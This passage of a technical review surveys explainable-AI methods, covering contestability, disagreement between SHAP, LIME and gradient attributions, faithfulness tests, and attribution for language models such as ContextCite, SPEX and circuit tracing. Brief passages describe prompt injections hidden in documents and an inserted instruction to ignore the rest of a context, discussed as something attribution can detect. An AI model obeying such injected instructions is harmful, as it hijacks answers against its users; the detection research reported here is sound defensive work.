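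Being informative is therefore a minimum requirement, as Günther and colleagues stress, and does not measure how much a reader learns. The reader must also be told what is known about the model. For example, a lender that uses a shallow decision tree gives its applicants nothing extra to reason from unless it tells them the tree's depth.

### Contesting a decision

A person seeking recourse takes the model as given and changes the input, while a person contesting a decision argues that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat contestability as the counterpart to recourse and argue that researchers have neglected it because it lacked a formal definition. They conclude that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors are of limited value for contesting decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed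 policy submissions and found little discussion of what an explanation should contain to help someone contest a decision.

The theorems help explain why standard explanations are weak evidence in a dispute. An applicant may want to argue that the lender ignores savings or treats similar customers inconsistently. Both claims concern the model's behaviour across many inputs. An attribution of 0 for savings does not show that the lender ignores them, and a few explanations of other customers' decisions do not show inconsistent treatment unless the applicant also knows something about the model's complexity.

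A single comparison can prove some claims about a model. If two inputs differ only in recorded race and the model gives them different decisions, it uses race, however complex it is. A weak counterfactual is enough to prove this, even when it is uninformative under Günther and colleagues' definition. That definition is based on random samples of inputs, which may never include the one input that matters to the applicant.

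Applicants would therefore often benefit more from choosing the comparison themselves. A lender could let them, or a regulator acting for them, submit altered versions of their file and see the resulting decisions. Each result would be a fact about the model that requires no assumption about the model's smoothness or depth. Applicants would still need a legal or factual standard to show that the original decision was wrong.

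## Disagreement between methods and tests of faithfulness

People often check one explanation method by running a second. This check can fail completely for the lender's model, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², and the applicant at (2, 1). Shapley values give income all the credit with the baseline (0, 1) and savings all the credit with the baseline (2, 0). Both calculations are correct, because they compare the applicant with different baselines. Other conflicts come from noise in the calculation and need a different remedy.

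### Measuring disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought it pointless to compare the numbers, because LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

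The researchers based six measures on these habits. Each measure compares two explanations of the same prediction. The "top k" are the k features with the largest absolute attribution values. The last column gives the average result for two explanations with random rankings and signs, for d = 7 features and k = 5.

| Measure | Definition | Two random explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-k overlap) | Share of the top k features that both have in common | k/d = 0.71 |
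| Rank agreement | Share that both have in common at the same rank | 1/d = 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both have in common with the same sign | k/(2d) = 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same rank and sign | 1/(2d) = 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient: 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.5 |

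Krishna and colleagues count a feature agreement below 0.75, or a rank correlation below 0.5, as a non-trivial disagreement. But two random explanations reach a feature agreement of 0.71 with these settings, so a value of 0.8 would be weak evidence that two methods agree. Rank correlation is easier to interpret because its chance level is always 0.

Two methods can also share most of their top features but rank them differently. In a credit-risk example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten top features overall. The rank correlation among those eight was 0.52, which could easily arise by chance with so few features, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

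### The disagreement study

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets: COMPAS (risk scores for 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features), German credit records, news articles and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found.

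For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups agreed poorly with each other. Han and colleagues' framework predicts this division, since the first two methods return slopes and the other two multiply slopes by feature values.

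On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels. A figure for disagreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the features and the pair of methods.

To learn how people deal with such conflicts, the researchers showed 25 participants, about half of them academics, five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. They chose pairs that disagreed strongly, so the study doesn't measure how common disagreement is. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that included it and gradient times input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.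 In another 32%, participants said that one explanation better matched their intuition. This last reason is the most worrying, because someone who picks the explanation they expected will not discover that a model works in an unexpected way.

The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners use ad hoc rules or do not know how to resolve disagreements. This refers to 12 of the 14 participants who reported meeting disagreements in their own work. Half of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no clear procedure, and 14% used a measure such as fidelity to the model. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but it suggests that there was no accepted procedure.

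### Different questions

Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for deciding whether two methods really disagree. The analyst first makes sure that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and then measures each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. Only a conflict that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise argues that most conflicts come from how methods measure effects and from the baseline, rather than from differences in quality.

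Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this claim in *GRANITE*. If two attributions treat absent features in the same way and differ only in how they divide interactions between features, the difference between a feature's two scores is a weighted sum of the interactions involving that feature. With the baseline (0, 0), for instance, the applicant's pure effects, Shapley values and full effects differ only by half or all of the interaction between income and savings. If two attributions divide interactions in the same way but one uses conditional and the other interventional expectations, their difference comes entirely from dependence between features.

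Attributions should therefore agree in regions of the data where interactions and dependence are weak. *GRANITE* uses a small decision tree to divide the data into such regions and explains each case relative to its own region. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bike rentals, where the hour of the day interacts with whether it is a working day, because commuters ride at rush hour on working days. With trees of depth three, which have at most eight regions, the disagreement fell to between 2% and 16% of its original size across three kinds of model and four pairs of measures, such as full and pure effects. The comparison did not include LIME.

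Changing the region can make the methods agree, but it also changes what their attributions measure. Within a region that contains only working days, the working-day feature gets no credit, although it strongly affects the model's predictions overall. Smooth interactions are also harder to remove than abrupt ones. The product of income and savings in the lender's model becomes nearly additive only in regions so narrow that one of the two hardly varies.

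### Estimation error

The best recent measurement of noise in SHAP is in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). Hwang, Lee and colleagues kept the trained model and the input fixed and reran the explainer five times, each time filling in absent features from a new sample of 100 records, the size SHAP's own tutorials commonly use.

The results varied widely between datasets. For a transformer network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features, two SHAP runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. A sampling method designed to better represent the full data reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96% to 97% of runs. On these smaller datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did.

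Hwang and colleagues also found that the choice of measure can hide the problem. The ordinary distance between two lists of attributions almost never exceeded the level they expected from random variation, even where the top three features often changed. The same can happen with the lender's model. Suppose half of the customers are at (0, 1) and half at (2, 0), so that the exact attribution is (1, 1). With 100 sampled customers, income's attribution usually falls between 0.8 and 1.2, a modest error. Yet income ranks first in about 46% of runs and savings in another 46%. More samples would shrink the error but never settle the order, because the exact attributions are equal, so an honest report would say that the two features are tied.

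Stability can also be misleading. Replacing the sampled records with a few cluster centres made runs much more consistent, but on the borrower data, the top three features in 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations differed substantially from those computed with all the training records. The centres form a different baseline distribution, so the method consistently estimates a different quantity.

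Telnoff and colleagues' reruns showed that LIME has the same problem. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sensibly first compares each method with itself across random seeds, then calls a change large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes that reruns alone produce.

### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Two methods can agree and both misdescribe the model, so tests of *faithfulness* compare an explanation with the model's behaviour. Each test has to specify which behaviour to use in the comparison.

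A *deletion* test replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly, giving a small area under the curve of score against features replaced. An *insertion* test starts from a baseline input and adds the features in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Both tests assume that the replacement value represents a feature's absence and that the model's outputs for partly replaced inputs are meaningful.

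For the applicant, the replacement value decides which ranking wins:

| Replacement for (income, savings) | Score after replacing income first | Score after replacing savings first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | Savings first |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 1.62 | Income first |

The deletion test therefore favours methods that remove features in the same way it does, such as occlusion or Shapley values with a matching baseline. Han and colleagues found the same bias on real data, where each group of methods did best on its own kind of perturbation. Kavak and Wachinger's more recent comparison partly avoided this bias by testing different paths between the same endpoints.

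Sara Hooker and colleagues objected in 2019 that a score may fall only because the model handles damaged inputs poorly. Their test, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), masks the highest-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, masking its top features should reduce accuracy more than masking features at random. According to *Position* (2026), which reviews this work, many popular methods did no better than random, and the order of the methods varied between datasets.

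The result is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it seems, because retraining replaces the model that the attribution was meant to describe. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, and the original model relies mainly on x1, slightly on x3 and not at all on x2. An interventional attribution correctly ranks x1 first and x3 second. When the test removes x1 and x3, the retrained model uses x2 and stays accurate. ROAR therefore measures how much information the data lose, which favours attributions that give credit to correlated features, as conditional Shapley values do. It also requires a new training run for every point on the curve, which has kept most applications small.

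### Infidelity

*Infidelity*, a measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced, treats an attribution φ as a prediction of how the score responds to changes. It is the average squared error

E[ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ],

where I is a random change subtracted from the input, and I·φ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. The attributions must be slopes for this to make sense, so contributions are first divided by the feature's distance from the baseline. The applicant's results for two particular changes are:

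| Attribution, as slopes | Squared error when savings fall by 0.1 | Squared error when both features fall to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, (1, 4) | 0.0004 | 16 |
| Integrated Gradients, (1/3, 4/3) | 0.061 | 0 |
| Shapley values, (1/2, 1) | 0.078 | 0 |

The gradient wins for the small change and loses badly for the large one. The zeros in the last column follow directly from completeness.

For any distribution of changes, the attribution with the lowest infidelity solves a least-squares regression. If the changes are independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the solution for the applicant is (1 + σ², 4), which SmoothGrad and the noisy version of LIME also approach. Choosing normal noise for an infidelity benchmark therefore determines in advance which attribution scores best.

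Yeh and colleagues also measured *max-sensitivity*, the largest change in an attribution when the input moves within a given radius. Smoothing an attribution reduced its sensitivity, and in their experiments it often reduced infidelity too. Low sensitivity alone doesn't show that an attribution is faithful, since one that gives the same values for every input has a sensitivity of 0.

### Random weights and planted features

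Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the attributions before and after. An attribution map that barely changes cannot reflect what the network learned. In a second check, they trained the network on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during backpropagation, failed both checks. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed.

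This check favours any method that is sensitive to the weights, whether or not it uses them sensibly. Random numbers generated from the weights would pass. A correct attribution can also fail. For example, with the baseline (0, 0), the applicant's Shapley values stay at (1, 1) when the lender's exponent on savings changes to another positive number, because Shapley values split every such product equally. Sarpong and Commey report in their 2026 survey that results depend on the implementation, the architecture and the dataset, so passing in one setting does not mean a method is reliable in general.

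Synthetic tests come closest to having a right answer. Bastings and colleagues plant in the training texts a word that gives away the label, verify that the trained classifier relies on it, and then check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. This is better than comparing attributions with words that people marked as relevant, because a classifier may use different words. The identification codes in Telnoff and colleagues' scanned documents were a similar shortcut that nobody had planted.

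A planted word is easy to attribute correctly because it acts alone, so there is no interaction to divide among features. With more complicated synthetic models, the designer has to define the right answer, and that definition favours one family of methods. For example, Han and colleagues' model-recovery test favours methods that report slopes.

The tests also disagree. Tomsett and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey review, found that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure is often ranked lowest by another. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on the direction of small changes add another test, which favours slopes. No test is neutral, so the useful one is the one whose perturbations resemble the changes the reader cares about.

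### Why counterfactuals need different scores

None of these tests applies directly to a counterfactual, which has no feature scores to rank or multiply. Researchers score counterfactuals by *validity*, the share that receive the requested output, and by the distance, sparsity and plausibility criteria that *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists. Search methods that optimise different criteria return different counterfactuals. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows ten algorithms giving widely varying counterfactuals for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset.

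Counterfactuals disagree in a different way from attributions. Two valid counterfactuals never contradict each other, because each states only that the model approves one particular input. Validity tests whether that statement is true, but any method that checks its result against the model passes. Distance and plausibility measure how useful the counterfactual is to the person who receives it. A distance of 0.41 and an infidelity of 0.061 have no common scale, so a table comparing counterfactuals with attributions cannot show which explains the model better.

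A common test would have to measure something that both kinds of explanation help a reader do, most obviously predict the model's output at new inputs. Günther and colleagues' definition of an informative explanation takes a similar approach and covers both families, but it gives only a yes or no answer. A score would measure how much better a reader predicts with the explanation than with the original prediction alone.

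The designer of such a test would have to fix the new inputs, the reader's prior knowledge and the penalty for having no answer, and each choice could change which method scores best. For example, suppose a reader of the applicant's explanations must predict the decision for someone with an income of 2 and savings of 1.3, whose true score is 3.38. The gradient gives an estimate of 3.2, which correctly implies a refusal. The nearest counterfactual is 0.39 from the applicant in Euclidean distance, so this person, who is only 0.3 away, must also be refused. If savings are 1.45 instead, the true score is 4.2 and the lender approves. The gradient's estimate is then 3.8, which wrongly implies a refusal, and the counterfactual doesn't determine the decision. The Shapley values (1, 1) give no prediction in either case without further assumptions about the model.

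### Checking explanations from outside

All of these tests require access to the model, but a customer or consumer group may have only the decisions and explanations that individual people received. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reports from earlier studies that a model's supplier can manipulate its explanations, for instance to hide discrimination. Günther and colleagues cite Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) for the conclusion that auditing local explanations afterwards is hard.

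Such an audit can need a lot of data. Suppose a lender gives each customer a local surrogate and claims that it holds for a neighbourhood containing one customer in 10,000. An auditor can catch a false surrogate only by finding another customer in that neighbourhood whose decision contradicts it. If 1,000 customers pool their records, about 90% of them have nobody else in their neighbourhood, so the auditor could not contradict their explanations even if the lender had invented them.

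Finding customers inside the neighbourhood becomes much harder as the number of features grows. If features are independent and evenly spread, and the neighbourhood covers a tenth of each feature's range, it contains one customer in a hundred when there are two features and one in ten billion when there are ten. An auditor who can submit chosen inputs avoids most of this difficulty by placing the test cases inside the neighbourhood.

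### Explanations as statistics

In 2025, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg proposed treating explanations as statistics of a function, which makes sense of much of the disagreement between methods. The mean and median income of the same customers can differ widely because they summarise different things, and a careful analyst picks the one that fits the question rather than asking which is faithful to the data. In the same way, the gradient (1, 4) and the Shapley values (1, 1) are two summaries of the lender's model at one applicant. An estimate of either from a finite sample should come with a margin of error, which would have exposed the instability that Hwang and colleagues found.

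Familiar statistics restrict what the data can look like. If incomes are never negative and their mean is 3, at most a quarter of customers can earn 12 or more, whatever the distribution. By Günther and colleagues' theorems, a customer's SHAP values place no comparable restriction on a decision tree of unlimited depth, so calling them a statistic does not make them useful to the person who receives them.

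The objection is right about a single explanation given to someone who knows nothing else about the model, but it is weaker when an analyst has many explanations and some knowledge of the model. For example, a counterfactual reveals more about a tree that is known to be shallow, just as a standard deviation reveals much more about a distribution that is known to be normal than about an arbitrary one.

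## Applying the definitions to language models

Nobody knows anything about a large language model in advance that is as useful as knowing a decision tree's depth. A language model takes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every possible next token. It generates an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. To explain an answer, an analyst therefore has to decide what counts as a feature, what it means to remove one, and which number to explain.

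### Features, removal and the number to explain

A feature can be a token, a sentence, a whole document or a unit inside the network. Scoring larger features takes fewer model calls, but a score for a document does not show which sentence in it mattered.

Removing a piece of text can mean deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder such as a mask token, or stopping the network from attending to it. Each can have side effects. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a context in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. A mask token keeps the other words in place, but many chat models were trained without one.

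The number to explain is usually the log-probability of the model's original answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is −1.02. The analyst keeps this answer fixed and recomputes its log-probability after each removal. This reduces a long text to a single score, but the score depends on the exact wording. If a removal makes the model write "Wilson" instead of "Steven Wilson", the log-probability of the original answer falls even though the meaning is the same.

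### ContextCite

ContextCite explains which sentences of a supplied context led a model to write a particular statement. It has five steps:

1. Split the context into d sentences and choose a statement from the model's answer.
2. Draw n random subsets of the sentences, keeping each sentence with probability ½, and delete the rest.
3. For each subset, run the model once to get the probability p of the original statement, given the remaining context, the question and the answer up to that point.
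4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p must stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a linear formula to the log-odds with the Lasso. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The last step minimises

Σ (yi − b − w·zi)² + λ·Σ |wj|,

where zi is the list of ones and zeros for subset i, yi is the resulting log-odds, b is the intercept and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the on/off version of LIME with equal weights for all samples. Without the penalty, the scores would approach Banzhaf values as the number of samples grew.

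In one example with Llama-3-8B, 32 model calls were enough to estimate the weights for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 weights from 32 results. The Lasso can when only a few sentences matter, because the number of calls it needs grows roughly as k·log d, where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total number. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether only a few sentences matter by removing them one at a time, and found that few changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

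The tests of ContextCite used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. One test deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the generated statement fell. Another measured how well the scores predicted the effect of deleting random sets of sentences. With 32 calls to the model, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Weighting the samples with the Shapley kernel gave worse results than weighting them equally.

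If the linear formula fits, a score can be converted directly into a change in odds. In one example, Llama-3-70B answered that Steven Wilson had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The sentence with the album's release date scored 7.96, so including it multiplies the odds of the statement by e^7.96, or almost 3,000.

The method measures what caused a statement, which may differ from what supports it. If the model produced the statement by misinterpreting a sentence, that sentence should get a high score even though it doesn't support the statement. If the model learned a fact in training, a sentence that states the fact may get a score near 0.

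A linear formula fits repeated information poorly. Suppose five sentences all contain the answer, and the log-odds are 4 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one sentence changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test gives each sentence 0. The Banzhaf value of each is 4/2⁴ = 0.25, and the Shapley value is 4/5 = 0.8. Only the Shapley values add up to 4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the formula on a few deletions not used to fit it, which would reveal such a poor fit.

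In a long answer, the context can also affect a statement indirectly, through earlier statements. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement follows from the first, so ContextCite may find no source for it in the context. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this in conversations by tracing attributions back through earlier turns. When it uses ContextCite, each call requires 64 passes over the conversation.

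ContextCite can also help find *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in a document to hijack the model's answer. It gave the injected text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it ranked the injected text first for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of computer-optimised ones, so the "more than 95%" that Cohen-Wang and colleagues report for both types is too high for this model.

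### A provable bound for removing one piece

ContextCite's accuracy depends on how well a linear formula fits. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove an error bound for estimates of leave-one-out scores. Computing these scores directly takes one model call for each of the n pieces of context. Their algorithm estimates all of them to within an error proportional to ε, with high probability, using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε calls. This number does not depend on n, and they prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reduce it by more than a constant factor.

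To get this result, Liaw and colleagues make removal gradual. Each piece of text has a weight between 0 and 1 that reduces attention to it throughout the network, and a weight of 1 removes it completely. The log-probability is then a smooth function of the weights, and the algorithm estimates this function's derivatives in random directions. The proof assumes *stability*, meaning that the higher-order terms of the function's Taylor series shrink quickly. Whether this assumption holds depends on how partial removal is defined, and Liaw and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on a definition.

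There is little evidence for the assumption so far. The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a single prompt with 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. The researchers computed the effect of that passage exactly and applied the algorithm to the other 11. The estimated terms shrank over the four orders they measured. They acknowledge that removing each passage in turn may be faster when there are only 12.

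### Interactions in long inputs

Leave-one-out scores and linear formulas miss interactions. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each is negative on its own and only the pair is positive. Shapley interaction indices can show this interaction, but 100 features form about 79 million groups of up to five. Before 2025, such methods could handle only about 20 features.

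Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reached about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few features. They write the value function as a Fourier series. For two features, let s1 and s2 be +1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. With the baseline (0, 0), the lender's value function is

v = ½ + ½·s1 + ½·s2 + ½·s1·s2,

which is 2 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. All the usual scores follow from the coefficients. A feature's Shapley value is twice the sum of c(S)/|S| over all sets S of odd size that contain it, where c(S) is the coefficient of S. For income this is 2·½ = 1, as before. The interaction index of the pair is 4·½ = 2.

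SPEX finds the large coefficients without checking every group. Masking a feature reverses the sign of every term that contains it, so each group produces its own pattern of sign changes across the masked inputs. Kang and colleagues choose the masks using an error-correcting code, so a decoding algorithm can identify the features in a group from its pattern, even if the measurements are noisy.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 features and interactions among up to five of them. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the smaller classifier DistilBERT, it predicted the effect of random masking up to 20% better than methods that score single features. For one question with a context of 128 sentences, its most important three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

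Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group has a strong interaction, its smaller subgroups usually do too. In their tests, dropping one feature from a top-ranked group produced another top-ranked group more than 80% of the time. Sums of decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs and reads the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set.

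Butler and colleagues also applied the method inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The features were *attention heads*, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. The researchers removed a head by setting its output to 0, and the quantity they explained was the model's accuracy on history questions. Choosing which heads to keep based on their interactions preserved more accuracy than choosing them with a linear formula.

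*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, the newest method in this line. ProxySHAP also fits trees, but computes their interactions exactly in polynomial time by adding up one small game per leaf. It can then correct the result by estimating the interactions in the part of the model's output that the trees missed. This correction makes the method exact once it has evaluated every subset, but with fewer samples it can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of model calls is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest interactions. For three-way interactions among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 calls. Across 54 datasets, not all of them text, ProxySHAP had lower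 errors than ProxySPEX.

All three methods can fail when their assumptions don't hold. For example, if an answer requires ten sentences to all be present, the Fourier series has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coefficients of equal size, so it is neither sparse nor low-order. Even correct interactions can be hard to use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers find SPEX's combinations of words difficult to interpret, and that the human annotations available for comparison list only single words.

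### Surrogates for a model's internal activations

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) fits a surrogate to a network's internal computation. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. The paper replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a *cross-layer transcoder*. This second network reads the activations at each layer, represents them with a small number of active features, and uses those features to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features, much as LIME minimises a loss plus a penalty for complexity.

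The transcoder's small errors build up over the layers. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the work, reports that the largest transcoder matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*. It keeps the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors for that prompt. At each layer it also adds an *error term*, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's version, so that its output is exactly the same as the original model's.

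With these quantities fixed, the connections between features are linear. The input to each active feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and these contributions are the links in an *attribution graph*. Completeness therefore holds for every feature in the graph as well as for the final output.

An error term can correct any surrogate at a single input, so the exact match does not show that the surrogate is right. LIME's linear formula for the lender predicted a score of 16/9 for the applicant. Adding a constant of 2/9 gives the correct score of 2 without changing the slopes. Similarly, error terms make the replacement model reproduce the answer without explaining the part of the calculation they stand for. If a feature receives a total input of 5, of which 2 comes from error terms, the graph leaves 40% of that input unexplained. The graph shows what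 an error term affects but not what produced it.

The error terms and attention patterns are correct only for the original prompt. A graph therefore cannot show how the model would process a different prompt, or why its attention heads attended to particular tokens. Analysts can test a graph by changing a feature's value and checking whether the original model's output changes as predicted. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* supports such interventions. A successful test is better evidence for a link in the graph than the exact match, because the error terms guarantee the match but not the test's success.

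### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

Researchers can also ask a language model directly what change to the input would have changed its answer, then check its reply by running the model on the edited input.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed a test in which they could also find the nearest counterfactual. Seven models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had two to four features with limited values, so each task had only 1,600 to 1,936 possible inputs. The researchers ran each model on every input, which revealed its complete decision boundary.

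When language models were simply asked for a counterfactual, their edits were usually valid but much too large. The edits from OpenAI's o3 changed its own prediction every time, but they overshot the nearest counterfactual by 16%, 42% and 50% of the largest possible distance in the three tasks. When asked to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, o3 chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases.

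When they asked for the smallest edit that would work, the edits were usually too small. Average validity across the seven models on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, validity fell to around 40%, though its valid edits overshot by only 1% to 2%. The table shows how often each model found a nearest counterfactual when asked for a minimal edit:

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
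|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9% | 11.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording. An unstable decision boundary therefore does not explain the failures.

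Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on ordinary text. Ten models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each then made a minimal edit to change its own answer. These are the shares of edits that worked for the smallest and largest model of each family:

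| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 94% | 94% |

Each doubling of model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Asking the model to first name the decisive words made its edits smaller and closer to what people had marked as important, but often less effective. For Qwen-2.5-72B on film reviews, the share of edits that worked fell from 94% to 83%. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to people while describing the model less accurately.

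Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The two results are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text each edit kept, but could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Reversing every opinion in a review is an easy way to change its label, but it shows little about which words mattered.

All the models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. Any model's proposed edit is useful as a candidate to test. When the possible inputs can be listed, as in Mayne and colleagues' tasks, searching them gives a better answer than asking the model.

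### Which guarantees carry over to text

Results that need only a value function on subsets apply unchanged to language models. Once the analyst has chosen the features, the method of removal and the number to explain, Shapley values are still unique and complete, and the Shapley kernel recovers them. The duality between sufficient and contrastive sets also holds when the features are sentences that are either present or absent. But a set of sentences that guarantees the answer whichever other sentences are deleted may no longer guarantee it if someone inserts a new sentence, such as an instruction to ignore the rest.

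No single baseline is natural for all text. When documents accompany a question, the question alone is a reasonable baseline, and the scores then divide up what the documents added to the model's existing knowledge. The words of a single sentence have no comparable baseline, because deleting half of them usually leaves something nobody would write.

Gradient methods lose more of their meaning. A network converts each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so gradients exist and Integrated Gradients still satisfies completeness. But almost every point on the line between two embeddings corresponds to no token. Bounds on how fast a score can change are also much less useful, because text has no arbitrarily small changes and adding the word "not" can reverse an answer.

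A strong counterfactual is still well defined once the analyst has chosen a distance between texts, but the analyst can rarely verify one. A prompt of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10 million versions that differ in one token and about 50 trillion that differ in two. Counterfactuals for free text are therefore almost always weak. If the model picks its tokens at random, its answer may also change between two runs on the same prompt, so a different answer after an edit may not be due to the edit. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers before and after the edit avoids this error.
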